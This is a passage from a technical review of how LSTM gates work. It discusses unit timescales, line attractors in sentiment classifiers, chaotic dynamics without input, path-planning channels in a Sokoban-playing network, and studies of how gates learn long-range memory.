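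The number units are probably such a case. Chien and colleagues measured timescales of only about three words for both units, and 128 of the 635 units analysed had longer ones. Yet Lakretz and colleagues found that the number units' forget gates stay high from the subject to the verb, across several words. The units may erase the old number when a new subject arrives. That would explain the short timescale, because the second part of a sentence like *the girl kicked the ball, and the boy caught it* usually begins with a new subject.

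Chien and colleagues also split the text at a full stop instead of a comma, by taking pairs of consecutive sentences and replacing the first. Most units then had timescales near zero, so a full stop removed context that would have survived a comma. A fixed rate of decay cannot explain this difference, because the loss of context would then depend only on the number of words.

This is strong evidence that most units respond to sentence boundaries, but weaker evidence that the forget gate is responsible. Chien and colleagues measured activations but did not report gate values. A closed output gate would also hide the old context for a while, and new content could outweigh that context. The behaviour may also reflect the training text. The Wikipedia test set for this network consists of unrelated sentences, and if the training set does too, carrying context past a full stop would not have improved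 the network's predictions.

Units nevertheless differ consistently in their typical timescales. Chien and colleagues measured the timescales by splitting sentences at the conjunction, then again by splitting them after the fifteenth word, and the two sets of measurements had a correlation of 0.83. Some units also seem to fade at a constant rate. In one test sequence, Mahto and colleagues found that the forget gates of units with an assigned timescale of about 362 words stayed at almost 1.0 at every word. These values are averages over ten neighbouring units, but if even one of the ten had fully erased its content, the average would have dropped to about 0.9.

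A slow unit can reset only if its input overcomes its bias. For a timescale of 362 words, the forget gate needs a weighted sum of about 5.9. To bring the gate down to 0.05, the current word and the hidden state must together contribute about −8.8. Ordinary words may not come close to this, but a full stop or a few strongly connected units could reach it.

In the English network, the syntax unit (unit 1150) has more strong connections to other units' input and forget gates than any other unit in its layer. Most of them go to units with medium and long timescales. Slower units generally have more of these connections (correlation 0.31), but Chien and colleagues did not find this pattern in a smaller LSTM with 100 units per layer.

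The two readings therefore conflict only for units whose forget gates hardly change. In other units, the bias can set the usual rate of decay while certain words or units override it. None of these studies reports how much each unit's forget gate varies over time. Comparing each unit's average gate value at full stops with its average at all other words would show how many units combine slow decay with a reset.

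## Whole-network explanations of a sentiment classifier and a Sokoban player

Units in an LSTM can pass content to each other, so a unit's forget gate doesn't determine how long the network remembers something. Some researchers have therefore studied how the state of the whole network changes from step to step. They explained much of what an LSTM does when it classifies the sentiment of reviews or plays Sokoban, mostly without assigning separate functions to the three gates.

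### Fixed points and line attractors

A network's state is a list of numbers, so we can picture it as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Each new word moves the point. A fixed point is a state that stays the same from one step to the next when no input arrives. It is an attractor if nearby states move towards it, as a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl.

A line attractor is a continuous row of fixed points and works like a level gutter. A marble rolls down the sides to the bottom and stays wherever it lands along the gutter. A push along the gutter moves it to a new resting place, so its position can store a running total of the pushes.

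The simplest line attractor in an LSTM is one unit with f = 1 and i = 0, which keeps any value. But a network can also hold a value with much lower forget gates. Suppose that each of two units keeps 90% of its own value and receives 9.9% of the other's:

```
new a = 0.9 a + 0.099 b
new b = 0.9 b + 0.099 a
```

| Starting values (a, b) | After 1 step | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.999, 0.999 | 0.98, 0.98 |
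| 1, −1 | 0.801, −0.801 | 0.01, −0.01 |
| 1, 0 | 0.900, 0.099 | 0.50, 0.48 |

In the first two rows, the pattern shrinks by a constant factor and keeps its shape. Such a pattern is called an eigenmode, and the factor is its eigenvalue. The formula for a forget gate's timescale also works for eigenvalues, giving about 1,000 steps for 0.999 and 4.5 steps for 0.801. Each unit alone would have a timescale of 9.5 steps, so the pair's 1,000-step timescale can't be inferred from the forget gates.

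### A classifier that adds up evidence

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained networks to classify reviews as positive or negative. Their main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews.

To find the sentiment classifier's fixed points, the researchers started from states that the network had visited and measured how far each one moved in a single step without input. They then adjusted each state to reduce this movement, using the kind of gradient method that usually adjusts weights. This produced about 500 states that hardly moved. They lay along a curve that ran in the direction the final layer uses to tell positive from negative.

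The network's state started near the middle of this curve. Words such as *amazing* pushed it towards one end and words such as *horrible* towards the other, while neutral words barely moved it. When the researchers stopped the input, the state came almost to rest within a few steps.

To measure how long a word's effect lasts, they approximated the network near each fixed point by a linear system:

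```
Δhₜ = A Δhₜ₋₁ + B xₜ
```

Δh is the distance from the fixed point in each dimension. A is a table of slopes that gives the effect of each old value on each new one, and B gives the effect of the input word on each new value. The equations for the two units above are a small example of A. In a linear system the effects of words add up, and a word's effect k steps later is Aᵏ B x.

The slowest eigenmode had a timescale of about 1,000 words and the next two about 100, while the rest faded faster. Over an average Yelp review of about 175 words, the slowest mode keeps about 84% of its content and the next two keep about 17%. The slowest mode pointed along the line of fixed points, and positive and negative words pushed it in opposite directions. Maheswaranathan and colleagues conclude that in nearly all cases the network simply counts positive and negative words.

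### What the linear approximation leaves out

The linear system's prediction for a single step was off by about 10% of the size of the state. The errors accumulated over many steps, and the linear system classified reviews much worse than the LSTM it approximated. A linear model trained from scratch did only about 3% worse than the LSTM. A linear system can do most of the task, but this approximation is not an accurate replacement for the trained network.

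The linear approximation also leaves out much of what gates can do, because gates multiply. Write i* and g* for the input gate and candidate at the fixed point, and Δi and Δg for the changes that words cause. The unit then adds

```
(i* + Δi)(g* + Δg) = i* g* + i* Δg + g* Δi + Δi Δg
```

A linear approximation drops the last term. Suppose i* is 0.5, g* is 0, and *good* raises the candidate by 0.8, so the unit adds 0.40. If a preceding *not* has lowered the input gate by 0.4, the unit adds only 0.08. The linear approximation still gives 0.40, because it drops the term that contains the whole effect of *not* on *good*.

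This makes the method likely to find a counter even if the gates also handle negation. Maheswaranathan and colleagues acknowledge that they have probably missed such a mechanism. A follow-up, *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020), examined it directly. In one experiment, a GRU learned an artificial task in which *extremely* strengthened the next word and *not* affected the next four. The trained network had a line attractor and faster eigenmodes that carried the temporary effects of the two words. A whole-network analysis can describe how context changes a word's effect without identifying which gate is responsible.

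### The same line with and without gates

Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained four kinds of network on three collections of reviews and analysed the best network of each kind. One kind had no gates, and another, the UGRNN, had a single update gate. The table gives the networks' accuracy in percent, and that of a simple classifier that ignores word order.

| Reviews | Word counts only | No gates | UGRNN | GRU | LSTM |
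|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 93.4 | 93.0 | 95.7 | 95.8 | 95.1 |
| IMDB films | 88.5 | 87.1 | 88.0 | 86.9 | 86.9 |
| Stanford film sentences | 79.7 | 78.1 | 77.7 | 80.3 | 80.1 |

Nearly all of the trained networks had an approximate line attractor, although the ungated network trained on Yelp also had an unstable oscillation. This mechanism therefore doesn't require gates, and describing it explains little about what each gate does.

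However, these tasks require little more than counting. On the IMDB reviews, no recurrent network did better than the classifier that uses only word counts. The gated networks clearly beat the ungated network only on Yelp, by two to three points. The line attractor does not explain that advantage, so the gates may matter most for the part of the task the analysis leaves unexplained.

For tasks with more than two classes, one can predict the shape of the attractor from the training data. Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, trained LSTMs, GRUs and UGRNNs to classify texts. With three news topics, the fixed points formed a rough triangle instead of a line, and the LSTM had two slow eigenmodes. Two dimensions are enough because only the differences between the three scores matter. With N separate topics, the attractor generally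 had N − 1 dimensions.

Star ratings from one to five needed only two dimensions, because the ratings are ordered. Aitken and colleagues could predict such reductions from how often each word occurred in each class, without using any information about gates. The strength of the penalty on large weights also affected the number of dimensions, but the type of network made no qualitative difference.

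Other work supports the same general point. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) compared networks on three tasks and found that the arrangement of their fixed points varied far less from network to network than the geometry of their states did. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) still treats the line attractor as the typical solution for sentiment classification.

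Gates can nevertheless make slow eigenmodes easier to obtain. Can, Krishnamurthy and Schwab (2020), in *Gating creates slow modes and controls phase-space complexity in GRUs and LSTMs*, calculated the eigenvalues of large LSTMs with random weights. Large weights into the forget gates, which push those gates towards 0 and 1, moved many eigenvalues close to 1. The input and output gates mainly affected the size of the largest eigenvalue. For a network at rest, with every value at zero, they derived a condition for staying there after a small disturbance:

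```
f + o × i × a < 1
```

Here a is the overall strength of the random connections from the hidden state to the candidates. With all gates at 0.5, the resting state is stable if a is below 2. Raising the forget gate to 0.9 lowers this limit to 0.4, because when units keep more of their content, weaker feedback is enough to make it grow.

This gate-level theory predicts the behaviour of a whole network, but it describes networks before training, and Can and colleagues did not test it on trained sentiment classifiers. An ungated network must instead produce its slow eigenmode through feedback between units, as in the two-unit example.

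### An LSTM with its input switched off

If each unit holds its value until a gate erases it, a network that receives no new words should keep its state. Laurent and von Brecht (2016), in *A recurrent neural network without chaos*, tested a case like this by training a 228-unit LSTM to predict the next word in the Penn Treebank and then replacing all its inputs with zeros.

The hidden state did not settle, and the plotted unit kept changing irregularly for 1,600 steps. Two runs of the network started from states that differed by at most a ten-millionth in each value. They agreed at first and then diverged completely, which is typical of a chaotic system.

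With real text, by contrast, two runs that started from very different states had converged after about 70 words, so the text determined the state.

Vakilipourtakalou and Mou (2020), in *How Chaotic Are Recurrent Neural Networks?*, got a different result when they ran an LSTM without input. Their 300-unit network, trained on *Anna Karenina*, ended at the same fixed point from all of about 15,000 random starting states. When it instead read each word it had just predicted, it fell into repeating cycles, which averaged about 4,000 words late in training.

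Vakilipourtakalou and Mou conclude that LSTMs are chaotic only with certain weights and not in realistic settings. But Laurent and von Brecht's chaotic LSTM was also trained on real text, and its perplexity of 105.1 was slightly better than the 109.7 that Jozefowicz and colleagues reported for an LSTM of the same size. Laurent and von Brecht's network differed from Vakilipourtakalou and Mou's in its text, size and training algorithm, and neither study establishes which difference matters.

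Neither network kept its whole state unchanged. The chaotic LSTM scrambled its state, and the other eventually reached the same state whatever it had stored before. Single units could still have held their values for a while. Laurent and von Brecht plotted only one hidden value and no gates. Vakilipourtakalou and Mou studied where the state ended up, which is little evidence of how much of it survives over the length of a sentence.

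An input of zero is also an unfamiliar input that the gates respond to like any other, so it does not pause the network. In the sentiment classifier, zero happened to be almost identical to the average word, but the language-model studies do not report checking this. A number unit's gates hold their values between subject and verb partly because other units respond to the words there, so removing the words removes part of what keeps the gates steady.

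A network's behaviour without input can also be a poor guide to its behaviour with input. Torre, Viscione and colleagues trained ungated networks to imitate random sequences in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025). The networks settled at a single fixed point without input, but with random input they circled through a series of states that determined their output. The fixed point explained little of this behaviour.

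Laurent and von Brecht also designed a gated network that cannot become chaotic:

```
hₜ = fₜ ⊙ tanh(hₜ₋₁) + iₜ ⊙ tanh(W xₜ)
```

This network, like Levy and colleagues' simplified LSTM, has no output gate, and its candidate does not depend on context. The researchers proved that without input, every unit in the network decays to zero at a rate that depends on the unit's forget gate. In a trained two-layer version, the slowest units kept their content for 10 to 20 steps in the first layer and about 100 in the second.

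With 20 million weights, the simpler network reached a perplexity of 74.9 on the Penn Treebank, compared with 74.3 for an LSTM. The complicated behaviour an LSTM shows when it receives no input therefore contributes little to its performance on this task. The usual description of the forget gate is accurate for the simpler network, because its units have no other way to keep their old content when the input stops.

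### How a network plans in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid of floor and walls until each box stands on a target. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. The network analysed in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* learned the game through reinforcement learning, with rewards for placing boxes and solving levels. Each training level had four boxes on a 10 × 10 grid.

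The network has three LSTM layers with 32 channels each. A channel is a grid of units, one for every square of the level, and all units in a channel share the same weights. These weights, called convolutional kernels, connect each unit to units at the same square and the eight surrounding squares. The three layers run three times before each move.

The researchers inspected all 96 channels and found that 59 of them represent planned paths. For example, high activity in a "box right" channel at a square means that the network plans to push a box right from there. Some of these channels represent moves up to about ten steps ahead, and others later moves.

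The network constructs a path in stages:

1. The image of the level activates path channels next to the boxes and targets.
2. The recurrent weights extend each path by one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Weaker weights start a turn when a path cannot continue straight ahead.
3. A wall or other obstacle produces negative activity. The same weights spread it back along the path and remove the steps that led there.
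4. If two paths for a box compete, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger path remains.

The researchers tested this explanation by changing the activity of channels in the trained network.

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Erase the previous values of all 59 path channels | solve rate fell by 57.6% |
| Erase those of 37 randomly chosen path channels | solve rate fell by 41.3% |
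| Erase those of the 37 other channels | solve rate fell by 10.5% |
| Rewrite the box and player paths to force a different move | worked in 88.1% of cases |
| Rewrite the channels that select the next move | worked in 98.9 to 99.7% of cases |
| Make negative activity positive, in channels for later moves | prevented the removal of a path step in 85.1% of cases |
| The same, in channels for the next few moves | prevented it in 48.9% of cases |

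The explanation also predicted behaviour that would otherwise be surprising. The network normally takes the shorter of two paths, and the researchers suspected that this was only because shorter paths connect sooner. To test this, they started the network with two paths, of 13 and 7 squares, each missing two squares. It chose the longer path, but it chose the shorter one when the longer path was missing three squares instead of two.

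In larger levels, activity faded before the paths connected. Multiplying the recurrent weights by 1.2 let the network solve a type of zigzag level up to 25 squares wide instead of 15.

The researchers found path channels and similar weights in four more networks with different random starting weights. Their explanation is incomplete, because they could not interpret 21 of the main network's channels and do not know what determines when it switches from one box to another.

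### What the gates do in the Sokoban network

The weights into the candidate and the three gates extend a path. The researchers averaged over all four to display the pattern. Many of the individual weights look different from this average, but the explanation of how paths grow does not depend on which gate does what. It does show that the gates help compute the plan, which counts against the claim that they only regulate content supplied by the candidate.

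The researchers also measured how much each part matters by fixing it at its average value during the first of the three runs before every move. Fixing the forget gates lowered performance by 2.7%, and fixing the previous cell state lowered it by 21.3%. When they fixed any one of the candidates, the input gates, the output gates or the hidden state, the network solved no levels.

Most of the memory therefore passes through the hidden state. At each step, it feeds the candidates and gates, which rebuild the plan, much as the two units in the earlier example renew each other's values. The researchers found the forget gate important only in the channels that select the next move, where it lets activity build up at the player's square.

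The network may still need forget gates, because even a constant gate lets content fade and the gates varied normally in the other two runs.

The output gate in this network uses tanh instead of the sigmoid, so it ranges from −1 to 1 and can reverse the sign of what it multiplies. If the candidate is −0.5, the input gate is 0.9, and the old cell state contributes nothing, the new cell state is −0.45. An output gate of −0.8 then gives a hidden state of about +0.34, while an output gate of +0.8 gives about −0.34. The sign decides whether the network extends a path or removes it, so the output gate supplies part of the content. In the researchers' detailed example of a path that runs into a wall, the negative activity comes from the output gate. An ordinary output gate cannot reverse the sign, which limits how far the result applies to standard LSTMs.

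One input gate behaves much as the standard account predicts. Suppose one box has to move right from a square and another later has to move down from it. A channel for later moves stores the downward push. The channel for imminent rightward pushes lowers the input gate of the channel for imminent downward pushes, which keeps the later push out. Once the first push is over, the gate rises and lets the second push in. The evidence comes from the weights and from activity averaged over many such squares. The researchers did not force the gate open to see whether the second push would enter too early.

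### When gates add to a whole-network explanation

Defenders of the standard account can reply that explanations of gates are compatible with explanations of whole networks. In the two-unit example, it is true both that each unit keeps 90% of its value and that the pair keeps 99.9%. Torre and colleagues explained their ungated networks at both levels. They described how the whole state moves in a circle, then identified a small group of units that trigger its transitions from one part of the circle to another, and confirmed the units' role by intervening on them.

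The number units in an LSTM are a similar case. One unit's input gate closes at the noun between the subject and the verb. A researcher can check this at each word, but could not infer it just from knowing that the network carries a plural from subject to verb. Maheswaranathan and colleagues report no gate values for the sentiment classifier, so nobody knows whether its gates have comparable roles.

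The reply is useful only if knowing the gates improves predictions. Researchers could test this by training many sentiment classifiers and selecting some with the same slowest timescale. Some might have forget gates close to 1, while others might maintain their total through feedback between units. The whole-network explanation predicts that both groups respond similarly to ordinary reviews. If researchers then cut the feedback, the two groups should behave differently. Over 20 steps, a unit with a forget gate at 0.999 would keep 98% of its content, but two units that had relied on feedback from each other, with forget gates at 0.9, would each keep only 12%. If researchers could use the gate values to predict which classifiers would fail, the gates would add information that the shared line attractor does not contain.

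Researchers could also check whether the linear approximation makes its largest errors at words where the gates move furthest from their fixed-point values. If it does, adding back the products of gate changes and candidate changes should remove more of the error than adding other terms of similar complexity.

In the Sokoban network, forcing open the input gate that holds back a later push should make the network push a box in the wrong direction, but only at squares where two planned pushes overlap. Holding the forget gates of the same channels at a fixed value should have little effect at those squares. The published experiments don't test these predictions because they fix each kind of gate across the whole network.

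## How gates learn useful values

The sixth claim of the standard account is that gates make long-range memory learnable. The usual argument is that a forget gate near 1 lets the error signal travel back along the cell state almost undiminished, and *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) still explains LSTMs this way. In *The RNN Homunculus*, Fan, Manolache and van Gemert (2026) call this explanation correct but incomplete. The network has to learn the gate values that protect the error signal, and the signal is unprotected until it does.

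The title refers to a theory of vision in which a small observer inside the head looks at the images from the eyes. The theory doesn't explain how that observer sees. LSTM gates raise a similar problem, because a gate computes σ(W x + U h + b), which is the equation of an ordinary recurrent network with a different squashing function. If an ordinary network can't learn to carry information over a long gap, it is unclear why a gate could learn when to keep it. In *The Homunculus in Deep Learning*, the master's thesis that preceded the paper, Fan (2026) recalls first asking this question in one of van Gemert's lectures.

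### The learning signal at a forget gate

Suppose that a network makes a single prediction after the last step, T. Let sₜ be the slope of its error with respect to a unit's cell state at step t. The cell equation then gives

```
slope for the forget gate at step t = sₜ × cₜ₋₁
sₜ = s_T × fₜ₊₁ × fₜ₊₂ × … × f_T
```

The factor cₜ₋₁ means that a forget gate learns nothing while the cell is empty, so a unit has to store something before it can learn to keep it. The factor sₜ shrinks with distance, because every later forget gate multiplies it. (The second line covers only the route along the cell state.)

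To reach the gate's weights, the signal must also pass through the sigmoid, which multiplies it by f(1 − f). The table combines both effects for a constant forget gate value, with s_T and cₜ₋₁ set to 1.

| Forget gate | Slope of the sigmoid | Signal 10 steps before the end | Signal 100 steps before the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0002 | 2 × 10⁻³¹ |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.000002 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.009 | 0.004 |
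| 0.999 | 0.0010 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |

Over 100 steps, the signal is strongest when the gate is at about 0.99, which would preserve 37% of the content. A gate at 0.5 gets almost no signal. Above 0.99, the signal weakens mainly because the sigmoid flattens. For a simplified problem with one unit, Ohno and colleagues prove that the gate's distance from 1 shrinks in inverse proportion to training time. Moving from 0.99 to 0.999 therefore takes about ten times as long as from 0.9 to 0.99.

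A gate uses the same weights at every step, so training adds up the signals from all steps. On a long sequence, the late steps contribute most to this sum, but by then half-open gates have removed almost every trace of the early content. The sum can therefore be large and still contain almost no information about whether the unit should have kept that content.

### Gates that read only the current input

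One might hope to escape the problem by computing the gates from the current input alone, so that they no longer form a recurrent network of their own. Feng and colleagues' minimal LSTM does this for both its gates and its candidate. Fan and colleagues write its update as

```
hₜ = zₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + (1 − zₜ) ⊙ gₜ
```

where z is the share of the old state that the unit keeps. The previous state now affects the new one only through the product of z and h, so the learning signal has a single route back:

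```
slope for zₜ = (hₜ₋₁ − gₜ) × (slope for h_T) × zₜ₊₁ × zₜ₊₂ × … × z_T
```

If z never exceeds 0.9, at most 0.003% of the signal reaches a gate 100 steps before the end. Removing the hidden state from the gates simplifies the calculation, but the signal still shrinks with distance.

The result also matters for newer designs. *M²RNN* (2026) describes a recurrent language model whose forget gate depends only on the current input. The model multiplies its memory by that gate at each step, so the signal along this direct route shrinks in the same way.

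### Comparing the first and last numbers

Fan and colleagues tested their argument on sequences in which only two numbers matter. The network reads the whole sequence and then has to decide whether the two numbers are equal. They come either from the pair 0 and 1 or from the pair 2 and 3, and all other positions contain random filler from 4 to 11. There are four possible answers, because the network also has to identify the pair. These two made-up sequences follow the rules:

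```
long:   2 7 5 9 4 4 8 6 10 7 11 5 6 4 9 8 7 5 6 3
short:  8 5 4 7 11 9 6 6 4 10 7 2 5 8 3 9 4 6 10 5
```

Long-gap and short-gap sequences have the same total length, and both contain an unequal pair, 2 and 3. In a long-gap sequence, the two numbers are at the beginning and the end, while in a short-gap one they are at random places among the last ten positions.

The task is called temporal XOR, after the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Neither number alone is enough to tell whether the two are equal. A network that has forgotten the first number can still use the last one to narrow the four possible answers to two, and guessing between those gives an accuracy of 50%. Guessing among all four would give 25%.

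Useful gate values for this task are easy to find by hand. In a simpler version with only the numbers 0 and 1, two units are enough. One unit stores a 1 when the input is the number 1, and the other stores a 1 when the input is the number 0. At every other symbol, each unit keeps its content with f = 1 and i = 0. At the end, both units hold a 1 if the numbers differ, and only one does if they are equal.

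The trained GRUs and LSTMs were small, with ten units and about 1,000 weights. For each sequence length, Fan and colleagues trained every network from scratch on 1,000 sequences per answer. They used five sets of starting weights on each of five datasets, for a total of 25 runs per setting. All test sequences had long gaps.

### Short gaps in the training data

The table gives approximate accuracy on long test sequences, in percent.

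| Training sequences | Tested on | Ordinary network | GRU and LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with long gaps | both pairs | 50 | 50 |
| 20% with short gaps | both pairs | 50 | 90 or more |
| Short gaps only for 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 | 50 | above 90 |
| Short gaps only for 2 and 3 | 0 and 1 | 50 | 70 to 85 |

When every training sequence had a long gap, the ordinary network, the GRU and the LSTM all learned the task at short sequence lengths. As the sequences got longer, the ordinary network dropped to 50% first, and the GRU and LSTM eventually did too. When a fifth of the training sequences had short gaps, the GRU and LSTM learned to handle the long gaps.

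The ordinary network did not improve, although Fan and colleagues gave it 24 units in this condition. The gated networks bridged gaps that the ordinary one could not, which supports part of the sixth claim, but they did so only with suitable training data. A programming error probably did not cause the failures, because in Fan's thesis the same GRU and LSTM code performed about as well as expected on a standard digit-recognition task.

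Short gaps may help because some of them need very little memory. In about a fifth of the short-gap sequences, both numbers fall within the last five symbols, so even half-open gates preserve a trace of the first number. Opening the gates further at filler symbols then lets the network learn slightly longer gaps, and the same gate weights apply at every position.

The network also learns to compare two numbers from short-gap sequences, so better gates might not explain the whole improvement. Two further experiments suggest that learning to ignore filler matters too. In one, Fan and colleagues varied the size of the window at the end of the sequence in which the two numbers could appear. Accuracy was lower when the window was very small. The network can still learn the comparison from such sequences, but they contain little filler between the numbers and the end, so it gets little practice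 at ignoring filler. Very large windows also worked less well, presumably because they make the gaps long again.

In the other experiment, 40% of the sequences with 2 and 3 had short gaps, and none of those with 0 and 1 did. Accuracy on 0 and 1 still rose to between 70 and 85% on longer sequences, whereas it would have stayed at 50% if the short gaps had helped only with 2 and 3. The result was similar when sequences with 0 and 1 had the short gaps instead. Fan and colleagues suggest that networks learn to keep their state across filler, which both pairs share, but must still learn to store each pair's own numbers.

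Even so, the thesis acknowledges that this training resembles curriculum learning, in which a network learns from easy examples before hard ones. Fan proposes comparing two kinds of training sets, one that only shortens the gap and one that only simplifies the input. Another test would be to copy the gate weights from a successful network into a new one, freeze them, and train the remaining weights on long gaps only. If the gates were the main obstacle, the new network should succeed.

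### Gradients during training

To see how learning proceeds, Fan and colleagues compared two GRU runs on the 0-and-1 version of the task with sequences of 100 symbols. One run used only training sequences with long gaps, while the other used a mix in which 40% had short gaps.

With only long gaps, accuracy on the training sequences rose to about 70%, but accuracy on new sequences stayed near 50%, so the network was memorizing its training data. In the other run, training accuracy rose first, while accuracy on new long-gap sequences stayed near chance. After about 55 to 60 passes through the data, both climbed rapidly to 100%.

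For each position, Fan and colleagues also recorded the largest gradient that reached the hidden state during training. At early positions, it was about 10⁻¹² in the failed run and between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³ in the successful one. An LSTM showed the same kind of difference.

This fits the argument, but the recorded maximum doesn't show when in training the large gradients occurred. They may have helped the network learn to keep the first number, or appeared only after it had learned to do so. Comparing the gradients with the gate values at each stage of training would help distinguish these possibilities.

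### Gate values by type of symbol

The gate measurements also come from single runs. Every three passes through the data, Fan and colleagues averaged the gate values separately for filler symbols, the number 0 and the number 1. Each average covers all units and all occurrences of that type in a batch of training sequences.

In the successful GRU run, the network learned to keep more of its old state at filler inputs and less at the two numbers that matter. In the failed run, the average gate values for the three types of input were not clearly separated. The LSTM's forget gate values also rose at filler inputs, but Fan's thesis describes their averages at the two numbers as harder to interpret.

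The cell equation, rearranged, shows why the forget gate alone doesn't settle whether a cell keeps its content:

```
cₜ − cₜ₋₁ = iₜ gₜ − (1 − fₜ) cₜ₋₁
```

If the old cell state is 0.6 and the forget gate is at 0.95, the gate removes only 0.03. But if the product of the input gate and the candidate is −0.5, the cell state still drops to 0.07.

Fan and colleagues therefore also measured how much the whole hidden state changed at each symbol. When the training data contained only long gaps, the LSTM's changes grew during training at all three types of symbol. In the successful run, they became smaller at filler than at the two numbers. In the ordinary recurrent network, filler continued to cause large changes even when the training data included short gaps.

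Small changes can still add up. A network that loses 2% of its content at each filler symbol changes little at any one symbol, but keeps only about 14% after 98 of them. A nearly closed output gate would also keep the hidden state steady while the cell state changed. A more direct check would be to change the first number in a sequence and measure whether the cell state just before the last symbol differs.

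These measurements don't show that the gates caused the success, because Fan and colleagues didn't change any gate values in the trained networks. They acknowledge this and suggest such interventions for future work.

### Minimal LSTMs, Mamba and xLSTM

The paper also compares the LSTM with newer designs on the 0-and-1 version of the task. These include Feng and colleagues' minimal LSTM and minimal GRU; Mamba, a sequence model that uses the current input to control how much of its fixed-size memory it keeps; and xLSTM, which extends the LSTM with exponential gates and normalization. All the networks were small, with 546 to 1,676 weights.

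When all the gaps were long, the accuracy of the LSTM and both minimal networks approached chance level, 50% in this version, as the sequences got longer. The minimal networks' failure agrees with the calculation for gates that read only the current input. Mamba and xLSTM averaged above 80% at every length tested, although some of their runs failed on longer sequences.

When 40% of the training sequences had short gaps, both minimal networks scored 100% in every run. The LSTM scored 100% up to length 80 and about 85 to 95% beyond that. The minimal networks may have an advantage because their gates respond to a filler symbol the same way at any position. An LSTM's gates also depend on the hidden state, which can change over a longer sequence. The task suits gates that ignore context, since the filler numbers (2 to 9 in this version) never matter. A one-layer minimal LSTM had done poorly on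 Feng and colleagues' copying task.

Fan and colleagues don't know why Mamba and xLSTM learn more reliably from long gaps than the LSTM does. One possible reason is the models' starting values. Mamba started with small time steps, which make its memory change slowly, and xLSTM used a power-law rule for its starting biases. The LSTM's biases started at random values close to zero. But Mamba and xLSTM also have components that the LSTM lacks, such as normalization and a layer that combines neighbouring symbols, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the starting values.

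### A self-connection fixed at 1

The original LSTM avoided much of this problem because its self-connection was fixed at 1, so no gate had to learn that value. With every f equal to 1, the error slope sₜ equals s_T at every step along the cell state. The slope for an input gate is sₜ × gₜ, so even at the first step the input gate receives a signal that does not shrink with distance. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber reported that these networks learned tasks without short-gap examples, where even the shortest gap was over 1,000 steps.

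When Gers and colleagues added the forget gate, they replaced the fixed 1 with a value the network has to learn. This change created the problem that Fan and colleagues describe, even though the forget gate is now usually said to preserve the error signal.

The severity of the problem depends on where the gate starts. In the ten-unit LSTMs, the biases started between −0.32 and 0.32, which alone would put the forget gates between 0.42 and 0.58. Fan's thesis mentions that practitioners often use a positive bias, but the experiments did not follow this practice. The biases that Tallec and Ollivier derive from the expected delay would start the gates much closer to 1.

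The drop to 50% is therefore good evidence that small LSTMs with half-open forget gates fail on this task, but weaker evidence about LSTMs in general. Repeating the experiment with higher starting biases would show how much of the failure remains. The paper appeared in October 2026 and has no published reply or independent replication yet.

### How much data a long gap requires

Even a weak learning signal can be useful if enough training sequences confirm it. Livi (2025), in *Learnability Window in Gated Recurrent Neural Networks*, calculates how many sequences a network needs before the signal from a given gap stands out from the noise. The number is roughly proportional to

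```
(strength of the signal)^−κ
```

For noise that follows a bell curve, κ is 2, so halving the signal quadruples the data needed. If very large fluctuations are more common, κ is higher and the network needs even more data.

If the signal shrinks by 10% per step and κ is 2, a thousand times as much data would extend the longest learnable gap by only about 33 steps. If the signal instead shrank in inverse proportion to the gap, the same increase would make the longest learnable gap about 32 times longer. Livi concludes that slowing the decay of the signal helps more than adding data, and reports that experiments with LSTMs, GRUs and related networks support the theory. By this reasoning, adding more long-gap sequences would not have helped Fan and colleagues' LSTMs much.

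A second paper by Livi, *Anti-Collapse Dynamics and the Emergence of Multi-Time-Scale Learning in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026), argues that the design of a network does not determine how fast the signal fades. Training tends to pull unusually long timescales back towards the typical range, but rare, large fluctuations can push a few units far beyond it. If these fluctuations are strong enough, the network keeps some slow units and the signal fades more gradually. So although the fluctuations make a distant signal harder to detect, they may help the network keep the timescales it needs.

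Livi agrees with Fan and colleagues that gates do not guarantee long-range learning. Livi emphasizes that slow units depend on fluctuations during training, while Fan and colleagues emphasize the effect of changing the training data.

### Short gaps in text and images

Ordinary text contains many short gaps, since most verbs are close to their subjects and many quotations end within a few words. It may therefore give language models the kind of training examples that Fan and colleagues had to add to their artificial data. Karpathy and colleagues suggested something similar when their quote unit stayed active for longer than the 100 characters over which training propagated errors. Nobody has tested this explanation by removing the short gaps from a text.

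Such a test is difficult because shortening or lengthening a gap in real data usually changes other things. In preliminary experiments for the thesis, networks read images one pixel at a time, first as short sequences with many pixels left out and then as longer ones. Starting with the short sequences helped gated networks more than ordinary networks. But leaving out pixels also changes the image, so Fan could not tell whether the shorter gaps or the changed images caused the improvement.
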